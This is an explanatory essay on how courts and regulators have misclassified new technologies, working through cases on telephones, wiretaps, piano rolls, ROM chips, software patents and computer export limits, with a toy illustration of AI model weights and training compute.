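# How courts and regulators misclassify unfamiliar technical mechanisms, and what this means for AI rules

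## What it means to misclassify a mechanism

Legal rules attach consequences to categories. A law may tax "goods", forbid unauthorised "copies" or require a licence to sell a "firearm", and somebody has to decide whether a particular thing counts as one. The decision is easy for familiar things, but for a new technology it can depend on how the thing works. Judges and officials often have to learn this from the parties in front of them, and they sometimes misunderstand it. Such disputes arose over the telephone, the computer program, the financial derivative and the modified gene, and in the 2020s over artificial intelligence (AI).

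A technology's *mechanism* is the steps by which it produces its effect, as distinct from its appearance or use. A *legal category* is a class that a law names and attaches consequences to. *Misclassification* means placing a technology inside or outside a legal category because of a wrong or incomplete account of its mechanism.

### From a rule to a result

A legislature names a class and attaches a consequence to it. A fact-finder (a judge, jury or agency official) then describes the technology, and the consequence follows if the description matches the class, so much of the argument is about the description.

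In 1916 a federal court in Montana held that a statute on the forfeiture of wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas did not cover cars. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) use the case to show how much the outcome depends on which features the fact-finder picks out. The statute does not reach a car if the type of vehicle matters, but it could if the point is to punish people for bringing in liquor. Crootof and Ard call the features that matter to a rule its "legally salient characteristics". These vary from rule to rule, so four wheels may matter to a law on axle standards but not to a speed limit.

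Nothing in the dispute turned on a misunderstanding of the car. A contested classification is common, and only some contested classifications are misclassifications in the sense above. Three conditions pick them out:

1. The decision relied on a statement about how the technology works.
2. That statement was wrong or incomplete, or soon became so.
3. A correct statement could have changed the result.

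The requirement of reliance excludes many cases, because a court that largely does without an account of the mechanism has not relied on a false one. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, argue that courts usually treat a technology as a black box and look inside only when the legal question forces them to, as it does in product liability and some copyright disputes. Their main example of a court that did not look inside is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a proprietary risk score at sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence. The court showed little interest in how the developer had built the tool, which may be a serious failing but is not misclassification.

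The third condition excludes mistakes that don't change the outcome. If the Montana judge had believed that cars burn coal, he would have been wrong about the engine but would have reached the same decision.

The words "soon became so" are harder to apply, because every description eventually goes out of date. When Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, few people could practically make a gun at home. 3D printing and reinforced polymers later changed that, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). An assumption that holds for decades before failing looks more like a sound premise that expired than a mistake. No sharp line separates the two, and a misclassification need not imply carelessness. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) distinguishes two kinds of vagueness that philosophers have called "open texture". H. L. A. Hart's example was the word "vehicle",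 which clearly covers a working car and less clearly covers roller skates. A careful drafter can settle such cases in advance. Friedrich Waismann was concerned with cases that nobody could foresee, which careful drafting cannot settle in advance.

### Disputes that a better description would not settle

Some disagreements about technology are about values. Crootof and Ard's coursebook *Technology Law* (2025) gives the example of gig work. Whether an app's drivers are "employees" under current law is a question about applying a category, while whether treating them as contractors makes the labour market less fair is about what the law should do. Two people can agree on exactly how the app assigns rides and still disagree about fairness.

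Other disputes are about what a word in a rule means. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child. If a rule gives custody to the "mother", that word could then refer to either woman, as Bennett Moses points out, and understanding the procedure perfectly is not enough to decide which.

The US Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) shows how close a dispute over words can come to a dispute over mechanism. A bump stock is a replacement stock that lets the rest of the rifle slide back and forth. Recoil pushes the rifle backward and the trigger resets. The shooter's other hand keeps pressing the rifle forward, so the trigger bumps into a stationary finger and the rifle fires again. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The government argued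 that one pull starts the whole cycle and so counts as one function. The Court disagreed, six to three, and counted every bump as a separate function.

The *Cargill* opinion describes the mechanism in detail, so the decision plainly relied on an account of it. But the government and the majority described the same cycle and disagreed over what "function" means, a dispute about a statute that a majority of the appeals court had earlier found ambiguous. The federal firearms agency had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. It changed its position after a mass shooting in 2017, without having learned anything new about the device. *Cargill* may be right or wrong as a reading of the statute, but it is not a misclassification because it does not meet the second condition.

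### Reasoning by analogy

When judges form a picture of an unfamiliar technology, they usually do so by comparing it to something familiar. Crootof and Ard argue that every legal response to a new technology depends on analogy, even the demand for a new law, because whoever makes that demand has to show that the old comparisons fail. Courts have good reasons to use analogies. Extending an existing rule takes less work than writing a new one, and an analogy lets people who disagree about a law's ultimate purpose agree on a result.

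A single comparison can explain a device, draw attention to certain risks, and favour one party. Aereo, an American company, rented subscribers small antennas with which they could record broadcast television and watch it over the internet. Its lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and recorder, which would have made it lawful. In 2014 the Supreme Court majority compared it to cable television, which made it infringing. The dissent compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. Crootof and Ard argue that each comparison captured part of the technology and hid another part. A New York court wrote of metaphors in 1926 that "starting as devices to liberate thought, they end often by enslaving it". Once a court has chosen a comparison, it tends to stick, because businesses and later courts adapt to it.

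*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's review of metaphors in technology policy for the Institute for Law & AI, cites an experiment suggesting that metaphors have a real but limited effect on policy preferences. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. Most of the virus group still preferred law and order, though by a smaller majority. These were study participants giving opinions on crime, so the result is only weak evidence about judges, who have briefs, experts and months to think.

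Scholars disagree about the remedy. According to Gervais's *A Method for the Madness of Tech Law* (2026), Ryan Calo argues in a 2025 book that the field's reliance on intuition and analogy no longer suffices. Crootof and Ard regard analogies as irreplaceable and want courts to state which features make a comparison apt, consider alternatives and revisit the choice as the technology changes. Their proposal has a practical advantage because an engineer can check the factual claim inside an analogy once a judge writes down why one thing is like another.

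### Five recurring problems

An *encoding* stores or sends information in a form that people cannot read directly, such as machine code or DNA. A DVD stores a film as tiny marks that a player can read, but a person looking at the disc sees only a rainbow sheen. Concluding that the disc contains no film would be a *readability error*, which means treating information as absent because a person cannot read it there. Courts faced this problem early with piano rolls, the perforated paper that drives a player piano.

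A *resemblance error* occurs when a decision-maker applies a rule to something because it looks like what the rule covers, even though it differs in the way that matters to the rule. Suppose a theatre bans candles because of fire, and an usher confiscates a battery-powered candle with a flickering bulb. It looks like a candle but has no flame. Crootof and Ard give the example of submarines in international law. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the same rule to submarines as to surface warships, forbidding them to sink a merchant vessel without first securing the safety of its passengers and crew. A small submarine has no room for these people and cannot safely escort the ship to port, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. However, the rule may not have been a mistake about mechanism. The 1936 text deals specifically with submarine warfare, so its drafters knew what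 they were regulating, and some states may have welcomed a rule that made submarines less useful.

Village shows often have a class for hand-knitted jumpers. The judges will disqualify a machine-knitted jumper even if it has the same wool and stitches and is just as warm. Their rule is a *process trigger*, meaning it applies because of how a thing was made, regardless of what the thing does. That is fine if the show exists to reward knitting. It becomes a problem when a rule's purpose concerns effects, such as safety, but the rule treats two products with the same effects differently.

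Rules also use *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what the lawmaker wants to control. A parent who wants less gaming may limit screen time to an hour a day. That works until the school moves homework onto a tablet. The limit is still as easy to enforce, but it now restricts homework too. Bennett Moses makes the same point with the rule "no vehicles in the park". If the rule's purpose is to reduce noise and pollution, it would needlessly exclude a silent, harmless "bubble car" and miss a noisy "hover car" that flew above the grass. The park authority could instead forbid disturbing noise, which is closer to the goal but much harder to apply. Lawmakers accept some mismatch between the proxy and the goal to get a rule that people can follow.

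Maas calls the resulting failure "governance misspecification". It occurs when a legal term fails to serve its goal, either because the drafters misunderstood the technology or because the technology changed. One of his examples is the Outer Space Treaty, which did not anticipate a Soviet system that could position nuclear weapons in space without technically placing them "in orbit".

The last problem is confusion between *actual and potential readings*, that is, between what a thing does now and what someone could make it do. In *VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court of the United States used everyday speech to explain why a kit of gun parts can already be a "weapon". People may call an IKEA table a table while it is still boards in a box, and an author may call her unfinished manuscript a novel. A tester who had never seen the kit built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes with common tools.

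A potential reading needs a limit, since few people would call a pile of unfinished logs a table. The Court found a benchmark in the statute, which expressly covers starter guns. These fire blanks, but a person without special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour. A kit that takes no more time, skill or equipment is therefore covered too. The Court left harder kits for later cases. Its method is useful well beyond guns, because a potential reading is manageable if the decision-maker specifies how much time, skill and equipment to assume. Problems arise when a rule concerns one reading and the evidence concerns the other.

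### Weights, training and FLOP

All five problems can arise with AI models, and a toy example is enough to show what the arguments are about. A model of this kind is a calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers; software first converts text or images into numbers. The *model weights* are the numbers that determine how much each input counts. Large models have billions of weights. Take one with two, which estimates a taxi fare from the distance (2 kilometres) and the waiting time (3 minutes), using weights of 0.5 and 1.0:

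output = (0.5 × 2) + (1.0 × 3) = 4

Suppose the true fare was 5. *Training* means adjusting the weights to shrink such gaps. A common method multiplies the gap by the input and by a small step size, here 0.05, and adds the result to the weight. The gap is 1, so one weight rises by 0.05 × 1 × 2 = 0.10, to 0.60, and the other by 0.05 × 1 × 3 = 0.15, to 1.15. The same ride now gives:

output = (0.60 × 2) + (1.15 × 3) = 4.65

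The gap has fallen from 1 to 0.35. After five such rounds the output is within 0.01 of the true fare. Real models stack a huge number of these sums in layers, with other simple operations between them, and train on far more examples, but they repeat the same cycle of producing an output, measuring the gap and adjusting.

The first estimate took two multiplications and one addition. The adjustment took six more operations: a subtraction to find the gap, three multiplications and two additions. That makes nine floating-point operations, or 9 FLOP, "floating-point" being the format computers usually use for fractional numbers. *Training compute* is the total over the whole of training, here 45 FLOP for five rounds. Engineers often estimate a large language model's training compute at six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. A model with 100 billion weights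 and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute differs from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. It also doesn't measure how well the model estimates fares.

If the rounds continue, the weights settle at about 0.65 and 1.23. Neither number is the fare of 5, yet the model returns 5 whenever it receives 2 and 3. Has it stored the fare? Weights of 1 and 1 would give the same answer, so nobody could work out from the weights alone which taxi ride produced them. With thousands of different rides, a model with only two weights could not reproduce every fare. A model with many more weights can fit some individual examples exactly while following a general pattern in the rest.

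Plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators called the models "collage tools" that hold compressed copies of their training pictures. According to the Institute for Law & AI review, critics answered that the models store no such copies and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Each analogy implies a claim about how the model works, which can be tested for a given model and picture.

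### What notorious cases cannot show

Collections of legal errors about technology draw on cases that people remember because they went wrong, while ordinary cases are rarely recorded. *Technology Law* argues that the legal system handles the great majority of innovations with little fuss. Its example is that nobody litigates whether last year's speed limit applies to this year's Honda Civic. Bennett Moses similarly notes that a car with electric windows is still a vehicle under traffic rules written before electric windows were invented.

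A list of ten famous blunders cannot show how often judges get technical questions wrong, because it does not include the number of decisions they came from. The error rate could be one in twenty or one in a hundred thousand. The list also omits unchallenged mistakes about how a machine works, so it can make errors seem rarer as well as more common. Measuring the error rate requires a sample of decisions chosen without regard to how the cases turned out, and a few researchers have tried to build one.

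## 1880–1986: Telephones, piano rolls and machine code

Individual cases can show how a description of a machine gets into a judgment and how later judges apply that description to other machines. Some of the earliest examples concern the telephone.

### Is a telephone a telegraph?

In 1869 the British Parliament gave the Postmaster-General, the minister in charge of the mail, a monopoly on sending telegrams. A telegram meant a message sent by telegraph, and "telegraph" included "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals". Every such apparatus then in use interrupted a current to produce clicks at the other end of the wire, which an operator translated from Morse code into words. Bell and Edison then developed the telephone, and when the Edison Telephone Company began connecting customers in London without a licence, the government sued.

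The company argued that an Act could not apply to a process nobody knew of when Parliament passed the Act. Two eminent physicists, William Thomson and George Stokes, gave affidavits in its support. In *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, Thomson recalled that he had once written a very general definition of "telegraph" for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and swore that he had never meant it to include Bell's or Edison's instrument. The engineers' own vocabulary was less helpful to the company. William Preece of the Post Office made notes on Edison's invention in June 1877, when people still called it a "speaking telegraph", according to *Edison's speaking telegraph*, a page from the archive of the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

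Thomson was right that the mechanism was new. A telegraph key opens and closes a circuit. In a telephone the current flows continuously and the speaker's voice changes its strength. Edison's transmitter did this with a piece of carbon, which let more current through when sound waves squeezed it. At the far end the varying current moved a diaphragm, which reproduced the speech.

A telephone sends a signal, as a telegraph does. Only a changing current travels along the wire, and the receiver turns it back into sound. The listener needs no training because the receiver does the decoding. The telephone therefore cannot be excluded from the definition on the ground that it carries the voice itself rather than signals that stand for words.

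Mr Justice Stephen gave judgment for the government in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* in December 1880. He accepted that nobody in Parliament had been thinking of telephones, but held that the legislators had chosen words wide enough to cover "future discoveries as to the use of electricity". He also considered what the legislation was for. An Act of 1863 let telegraph companies open streets, lay wires and put posts on roofs. Stephen thought it would be absurd if those powers depended on how a company used electricity to send information.

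The judgment relied on a true statement about how the telephone works, that it transmits communications by electric signals, so this was not a misclassification. Stephen applied something close to a *functional test*, which classifies a thing by what it does or allows, whatever its internal form. The Purple Motes blog post *classifying communications services* (2011) calls the decision reasonable and well argued, and criticizes Parliament for closing off a whole field of future inventions without good reason.

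Stephen's argument from purpose is weaker than his argument from the words. The need to dig up streets is a good reason to give a telephone company the power to dig, but it doesn't explain why the state should own the business. The 1869 monopoly needed its own justification, such as protecting the Post Office's telegraph revenue, and a judge could have asked whether that justification extended to telephones. The ruling mattered in practice because later inventors also needed the Post Office's permission. In 1888 an MP asked in the Commons why the owners of a "Writing Telegraph" should not get a licence on the same terms as other companies (*HC Deb 27 April 1888 vol 325 cc747-8*). English judges were still applying Stephen's reasoning in 2002, in a dispute over cloned embryos.

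### Listening without entering

During Prohibition, federal agents spent months tapping the telephone lines of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle. They attached their wires in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the defendants' homes. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that there had been no search, because the agents had not entered the defendants' property or taken anything. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the wires outside a house were no more part of it than the highways beside them.

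Taft understood how a wiretap works, but the legal category of "search" no longer fit. Judges had tied it to physical entry, which was a fair proxy for the loss of privacy when officials usually had to enter a house to learn its occupants' secrets. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, predicted that the government would one day be able to reproduce private papers in court without taking them out of the drawer.

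The entry rule then led to some odd distinctions. In 1942 the Court found no search when agents pressed a sensitive listening device against an office wall. In 1961 it found a search when police pushed a spike microphone through a wall until it touched a heating duct. Both devices picked up private conversation, and the cases differed legally only because the second device penetrated the wall by a few inches.

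The Court gave up the entry rule in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. It held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Later courts adopted Justice Harlan's test of whether a person has an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. That test is closer to the amendment's purpose than a rule about trespass, but much vaguer. The change took 39 years, and better information about telephones would probably not have sped it up.

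### Music on perforated paper

Copyright lawyers had trouble with the category "copy" at about the same time. By 1902 Americans were using more than 70,000 player pianos and similar instruments, and manufacturers made at least a million perforated music rolls that year. The Apollo Company sold rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", without paying the White-Smith company, which held the copyright in the sheet music.

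As a piano roll turns, its paper moves over a bar with a row of small air ducts, one for each note. The paper keeps a duct sealed until a hole passes over it. Air then enters the duct and works a pneumatic device that sounds the note. A hole's position across the paper therefore determines the pitch, its position along the paper determines when the note starts, and its length determines how long the note lasts. An arranger could encode a score as a roll by hand, using a ruler to mark where each hole should go.

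In *White-Smith Music Pub. Co. v. Apollo Co.*, the federal appeals court held that the holes in a piano roll were not another form of the composer's symbols but "mere adjuncts of a valve mechanism". White-Smith's lawyer had a good answer at the Supreme Court. He argued that the valves would work with the holes in any order, so the machine could not explain this particular order, which the manufacturer had taken from the song.

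In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the US Supreme Court also ruled for Apollo, but on different grounds. Justice Day adopted an expert witness's definition, under which a piece of music is copied only by writing or printing it "in intelligible notation". Some witnesses thought an operator might be able to read a roll with great skill and patience, but most of the testimony was against them, and Day concluded that rolls were not copies.

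He had several legal reasons for requiring a readable record. Composers had to deposit copies with the Librarian of Congress and print a copyright notice on a visible part of each one, and infringers forfeited every "sheet". Earlier US and English courts had ruled the same way on rolls and phonograph cylinders, and Congress had since amended the copyright statute without reversing them. An 1886 international copyright convention expressly allowed mechanical instruments to reproduce tunes. Under a wider definition, music box makers would also have been infringers, and music boxes were already familiar when Congress passed the copyright acts.

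Justice Holmes agreed with the result because of those precedents, but thought it gave copyright less scope than its purpose required. He reasoned that a composer invents a particular arrangement of sounds, so in principle "anything that mechanically reproduces that collocation of sounds ought to be held a copy". If the statute was too narrow for that, he thought Congress should widen it.

The appeals court made a plain readability error, because it said something false about the holes. The Supreme Court's position is easier to defend. Day described how arrangers transfer a score to paper and even called the rolls "records", so he did not deny that they contained the music. He held that "copy" meant a record people could read, which is a claim about the meaning of a word. A better account of the mechanism might not have changed the result, since Holmes understood it and still voted with the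 majority. But Day also called the rolls "parts of a machine", as though that settled whether they were copies, when a perforated roll is both a machine part and a record.

Congress responded within a year with the Copyright Act of 1909. According to Digital Law Online's *The History Of Software Copyright*, the Act gave composers control over any record of their work "from which it may be read or reproduced". But once a composer had allowed one recording, anyone else could make another under a compulsory licence. The Act solved the problem for music without changing the meaning of "copy", so the readability rule still applied to later machines.

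### From source code to a chip

In 1964 the US Copyright Office had to decide whether to register computer programs. In *A Case Study on Computer Programs*, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson traces the Office's hesitation to the piano-roll decision. The Office accepted programs under its "rule of doubt", but only if the applicant deposited a text that people could read. Officials reasoned that somebody who knew the code could read punched cards or print out their contents.

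A program exists in more than one form. Programmers write *source code* in a language that people can learn to read. A computer's processor cannot run this directly, so other software converts it into *object code*, also called machine code, which consists of ones and zeros. The Canadian Federal Court of Appeal's *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Mackintosh Computers Ltd* (1987) took an example from the Apple II, a popular home computer. One line of source code puts the number 47 into a small store inside the processor called Y. The same instruction appears below in source code, then in hexadecimal (a shorthand with sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and A to F), then in binary:

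LDY #$2F

A0 2F

1010 0000 0010 1111

A manufacturer can fix this last pattern in *read-only memory* (ROM), a chip whose tiny switches are each permanently set to one state for a 1 or another for a 0. The pattern remains when the power goes off. Nobody can read it by looking at the chip, but a program called a disassembler can convert it back into instructions such as LDY. The disassembler cannot recover the comments that programmers often write to explain their code, because those are not stored on the chip.

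### The chess computer

Data Cash sold a hand-held chess computer, CompuChess, with a program that a consultant had spent about seven months developing. In late 1978 a competitor, JS&A, began selling a chess computer with an identical ROM. Both sides assumed that a ROM could be a copy of a program and argued about other issues, but the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected that assumption in *Data Cash Systems, Inc. v. JS&A Group, Inc* (1979). Judge Flaum applied the law as it stood at the end of 1977, because Congress had kept that law in place for most questions about computers while a commission studied them. Relying on the piano-roll case, he held that a copy under that law had to be something that others could "see and read" with the naked eye.

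Flaum described source code as writing and the program in the ROM as "a mechanical tool or a machine part". He compared the chip to a finished building, which is not a copy of the architect's drawings. He also said that even the most highly trained programmers could not understand an object program.

That last statement was wrong, or at least badly incomplete. The trial judge in the Canadian case found that anyone could display an Apple program from its chip on a monitor in hexadecimal, and could convert it back into the original assembly language (the LDY form) without great difficulty. The comparison with a building is a resemblance error and fails for the same reason. A building results from carrying out the architect's instructions, whereas a ROM stores the programmer's instructions in a pattern of switches that matches the written program one for one.

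*Data Cash* comes closer to a true misclassification than the piano-roll decision does, because Judge Flaum relied on a false claim about how readable the code was. A correct account might not have changed the result, since the naked-eye rule excluded anything that needed a machine to read it, and Flaum believed that Congress had adopted the rule in 1909. He let the unfair competition claim go forward, which left the plaintiff another possible remedy. An appeals court upheld his copyright ruling in 1980 on other grounds.

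### Congress changes the definition

In the Copyright Act of 1976, Congress had already begun to replace the rule by defining a copy as a material object that holds a work "by any method now known or later developed", even if people can perceive the work only "with the aid of a machine or device". The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Tandy Corp. v. Personal Micro Computers, Inc* (1981) that a program on a silicon chip "falls easily within this definition". In 1980 Congress also added a definition of "computer program" to the Act and dropped the provision that had frozen the law.

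Defendants still argued that a copy must be intelligible to human beings, as a video game maker did before a federal appeals court in 1982. The judges replied that this requirement would create an "unlimited loophole", according to Digital Law Online's *Object Code*, because a competitor could freely duplicate the chip as long as he did not copy the printed text.

The same appeals court decided *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. Franklin sold a computer, the ACE 100, that could run software written for the Apple II. Janet Fisher (1983), in *Operating System Computer Programs Expressed in Object Code and Stored on ROM*, explains that Franklin made this possible by copying fourteen of Apple's operating system programs, which manage the computer's internal work. Apple said the programs took 46 months and more than $740,000 to develop. Franklin never denied the copying but argued that the programs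 could not be copyrighted, and the trial judge was unsure enough about this to refuse Apple an injunction.

The appeals court reversed him. Franklin argued that an operating system is a process or method, but the judges answered that Apple claimed only the instructions, not the method they carry out. They reasoned that instructions in a manual for a complicated machine are still writing when somebody uses them to run it. It also didn't matter that an operating system works inside the computer while other programs prepare tax returns, because the statutory definition covered any set of instructions for a computer.

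Franklin's argument about compatibility was better than its argument about unreadability. Software for the Apple II depended on the exact order of the operating system's signals, and a study Franklin had commissioned found no way to redesign the system without losing compatibility. Apple produced evidence that other operating systems were compatible. The court dismissed compatibility as a "commercial and competitive objective". Someone who fully understands the chip could still think the ruling gives the first manufacturer too much control over the market. The novelist John Hersey, a member of the commission that advised Congress, opposed any copyright in programs because he thought they were too mechanical for what copyright is meant to protect.

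### Impulses and patterns

The High Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *Computer Edge v Apple* (1986), which concerned a computer called the Wombat that contained duplicates of Apple's chips. A narrow majority held that the programs in the chips were neither literary works nor reproductions of the source code. The decision had little effect on later copying because Australia had amended its copyright law in 1984.

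A year later, the defendants in *Mackintosh* relied on the Australian judgment. Justice MacGuigan declined to follow it because the two countries had modelled their copyright laws on different English statutes, and because the Australian majority had regarded the program as a series of electrical impulses, a view that did not fit the Canadian trial judge's findings about the chips.

This disagreement is about mechanism. A running computer produces a rapid sequence of electrical impulses that vanish as they occur, and it would be strange to call them a piece of writing. But a ROM keeps its program even when the power is off and there are no impulses. The Canadian judges therefore looked at the fixed pattern of circuits in the chip. Justice Mahoney suggested that a claim to the impulses would have raised a harder question, like whether the owner of a recipe for rabbit pie was claiming the recipe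 or the pie. Judges in the 2020s had to make a similar choice of description when they asked whether model weights contain copies of training data.

The Canadian statute helped Apple a good deal. It gave authors the sole right to reproduce a work "in any material form whatever", a phrase taken from a British Act of 1911. Parliament had passed that Act after English judges, like American judges, ruled that piano rolls were not copies. It changed the general rule, whereas Congress in 1909 made a special provision for music. Canadian judges could therefore apply the wording to chips without waiting for a new law, and the Federal Court of Appeal noted that the statute did not require reproductions to be readable by humans.

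The judges agreed on the result but not on the reasoning. The trial judge had called object code a "translation" of the source code, and the statute also reserved the right to translate a work to its author. Justice Hugessen thought she had taken a metaphor literally. People speak of computer "languages", "memory" and "reading", he wrote, but computers are not thinking beings, and in his view a translation turns one human language into another. He did not think a chip was a literary work, since it contains no print or writing. He compared it to a printing plate, which the law also allows only the copyright owner to make.

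### Converting 53

While these copyright cases concerned the form in which a program exists, the US Supreme Court's *Gottschalk, Commissioner of Patents v. Benson et al* (1972) concerned the procedure a program carries out. Gary Benson and Arthur Tabbot of Bell Laboratories had applied to patent a method of converting numbers from one code to another. The method is simple enough to do by hand.

In pure binary, each place is worth twice as much as the place to its right, so 53 is 110101 (32 + 16 + 4 + 1). Binary-coded decimal instead encodes each decimal digit separately in four places. The digit 5 is 0101 and 3 is 0011, so 53 is 0101 0011. The obvious way to convert this to pure binary is to multiply the 5 by ten and add the 3.

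The patent application avoided ordinary multiplication. Moving a binary 1 one place to the left multiplies its value by 2, and moving it three places multiplies its value by 8. Since 2 + 8 = 10, adding both shifted versions has the same effect as multiplying by ten. The digit 5, or 0101, contains two 1s, one worth 1 and the other worth 4. The conversion therefore goes as follows:

1. Start with the units digit: 0011 (3).
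2. For the 1 worth 1, add 2 and 8: 0011 + 1010 = 1101 (13).
3. For the 1 worth 4, add 8 and 32: 1101 + 101000 = 110101 (53).

All six justices who took part refused the patent. Justice Douglas defined an algorithm as "a procedure for solving a given type of mathematical problem" and said the claimed method was one. Nobody may patent an idea, and he thought this patent would in practice cover one. The inventors had claimed every use of the method on a general-purpose digital computer, from running a train to searching law books. The formula had no substantial practical use without a computer, so the patent would have left other people no useful way to apply it.

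Douglas relied partly on the Court's rejection in the 1850s of Samuel Morse's attempt to patent all use of electromagnetism for printing characters at a distance. The justices had worried that a later inventor might find a better method and need Morse's permission to use it. A law Parliament passed in 1869 put British telephone companies in much the same position.

Douglas also wrote that a digital computer solves problems by doing arithmetic "as a person would do it by head and hand", citing an introductory book for hobbyists. Four decades later, the book's author, Ronald Benrey, told the Supreme Court in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Ronald M. Benrey in Support of Neither Party* that government lawyers had taken his sentence out of context. He had been using an analogy to explain the word "digital", and had stated plainly in the book that computers do not think.

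Benrey also argued that the Court had misunderstood the invention. Engineers already knew how to convert binary-coded decimal. The inventors claimed a way of ordering a machine's shifts and additions so that it ran faster and used less memory. An earlier design for the reverse conversion needed a stored table of 864 digits, while the inventors' method needed no table.

If Benrey is right, the Court relied on an incomplete account of the mechanism. But he concedes that the holding did not rest directly on the sentence he criticizes, and that the holding would have been correct if the inventors had claimed the conversion algorithm itself. Of the two claims in dispute, claim 13 comes close to doing that, because it lists only the steps for testing and adding digits worked through above. Claim 8 mentions a particular piece of hardware, a shift register. Benrey's criticism is therefore stronger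 for claim 8, but the Court did not treat the two claims separately.

### Newell and the broken models

The law professor Donald Chisum criticized *Benson* in detail in the *University of Pittsburgh Law Review*, and in 1986 Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, responded in the same journal. Newell's "The Models Are Broken, The Models Are Broken" objected more generally to the basic concepts that lawyers on both sides used to think about computing.

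Newell saw no useful distinction between mathematical and non-mathematical algorithms, or between numerical and non-numerical ones. To a computer scientist, an algorithm is any definite step-by-step procedure, including one for sorting names. The conversion above produces the pattern 110101, which is the number 53 in binary. In ASCII, a standard code for text, the same pattern is the character "5". A procedure that changes it may be doing arithmetic or editing a document, and you can't tell which from the pattern alone. Lawyers faced a related problem in the 2020s, when they had to decide whether a neural network is a "program".

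He was equally doubtful about separating mental steps from machine steps. People also follow procedures when they think, so an algorithm is the same kind of thing whether a person or a machine carries it out. Newell thought the opposite decision in *Benson* would have caused just as much confusion. He took no position on software patents and wanted lawyers to repair their concepts first.

Much of this criticism does not undermine the ruling. Douglas's worry about a patent that covers every practical use of a procedure applies to sorting names as much as to converting numbers, so it does not depend on deciding what counts as mathematics. He also denied that he was ruling out patents on all programs. He pointed out that a presidential commission had advised against such patents, that the Patent Office had no reliable way of searching earlier programs, and that the software industry had grown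 well without them. He thought Congress should investigate. These are sensible reasons for caution, and they do not require a precise theory of computation.

Newell's point is more convincing about what happened afterwards. In 1978 the Supreme Court summarised *Benson* as treating an algorithm, or mathematical formula, like a law of nature, which turned a rough definition into a legal category. Samuelson reports that few software developers then sought patents and most relied on trade secrets and licences. In 1981 the Court approved a patent on a rubber-curing process that included a program. By the mid-1980s the Patent Office was granting many kinds of software patent and refusing only "mathematical algorithms in the abstract", so its examiners had to apply the distinction that Newell thought nobody could draw.

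## The 1990s: Export limits on fast computers and encryption

In the 1990s US officials had to decide which computers and encryption programs were too useful to foreign armed forces to export freely. They relied largely on two numbers, a computer's theoretical speed and the length of an encryption key, as proxies for things that were harder to measure. This let officials avoid many arguments about what a device was, but the limits went out of date as ordinary computers got faster.

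### Rating a computer

Fast computers help engineers simulate nuclear explosions, design missiles and break codes. In 1991 the Commerce Department began using Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide which computers needed an export licence. From 1996 the CTP limit depended on the destination. Companies needed no licence to export to Tier 1 countries such as Japan, and could sell almost no fast computers to Tier 4 countries such as Iran. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

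The department set out the formula in *Category 4*, the computer chapter of its export control list. In simplified form, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out how many millions of operations each part of the processor can complete per second. Additions and multiplications that happen at the same time count as separate parts.
2. Multiply each result by 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96), where the word length is the number of bits in each number the processor handles. This factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers.
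3. Add the results, counting the fastest part in full and any others that share its memory at 75 per cent.

Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched in August 1999, is a good example. One version ran at 450 million cycles per second. In each cycle, its vector unit, which sped up graphics work, could do four 32-bit additions and four 32-bit multiplications, and its ordinary arithmetic unit could do one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication.

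32-bit additions: 4 × 450 × 2/3 = 1,200

32-bit multiplications: 4 × 450 × 2/3 = 1,200

64-bit additions: 1 × 450 × 1 = 450

64-bit multiplications: 1 × 450 × 1 = 450

CTP = 1,200 + 0.75 × (1,200 + 450 + 450) = 2,775 MTOPS

The technology website TechJunkie gives the same rating for this model.

The formula assumes that the processor never has to wait for data. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, notes that the formula leaves out the time needed to fetch data from memory, the speed of the wiring inside the machine and the way processors are connected. Officials, manufacturers and academics who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

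CTP also left out ordinary computers joined by a network. The drafters had considered these, and a note in the control list told exporters not to add together the ratings of machines on local or wide area networks. Such a note makes practical sense because a company ships computers one at a time and cannot know which ones the buyer will later connect.

### A desktop over the limit

When the G4 went on sale, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a Tier 3 country. They could sell one to a civilian buyer, but they had to notify the Commerce Department beforehand, any of several agencies could object within ten days, and officials had to check each computer on site after delivery. These conditions were designed for supercomputers and made little sense for a desktop.

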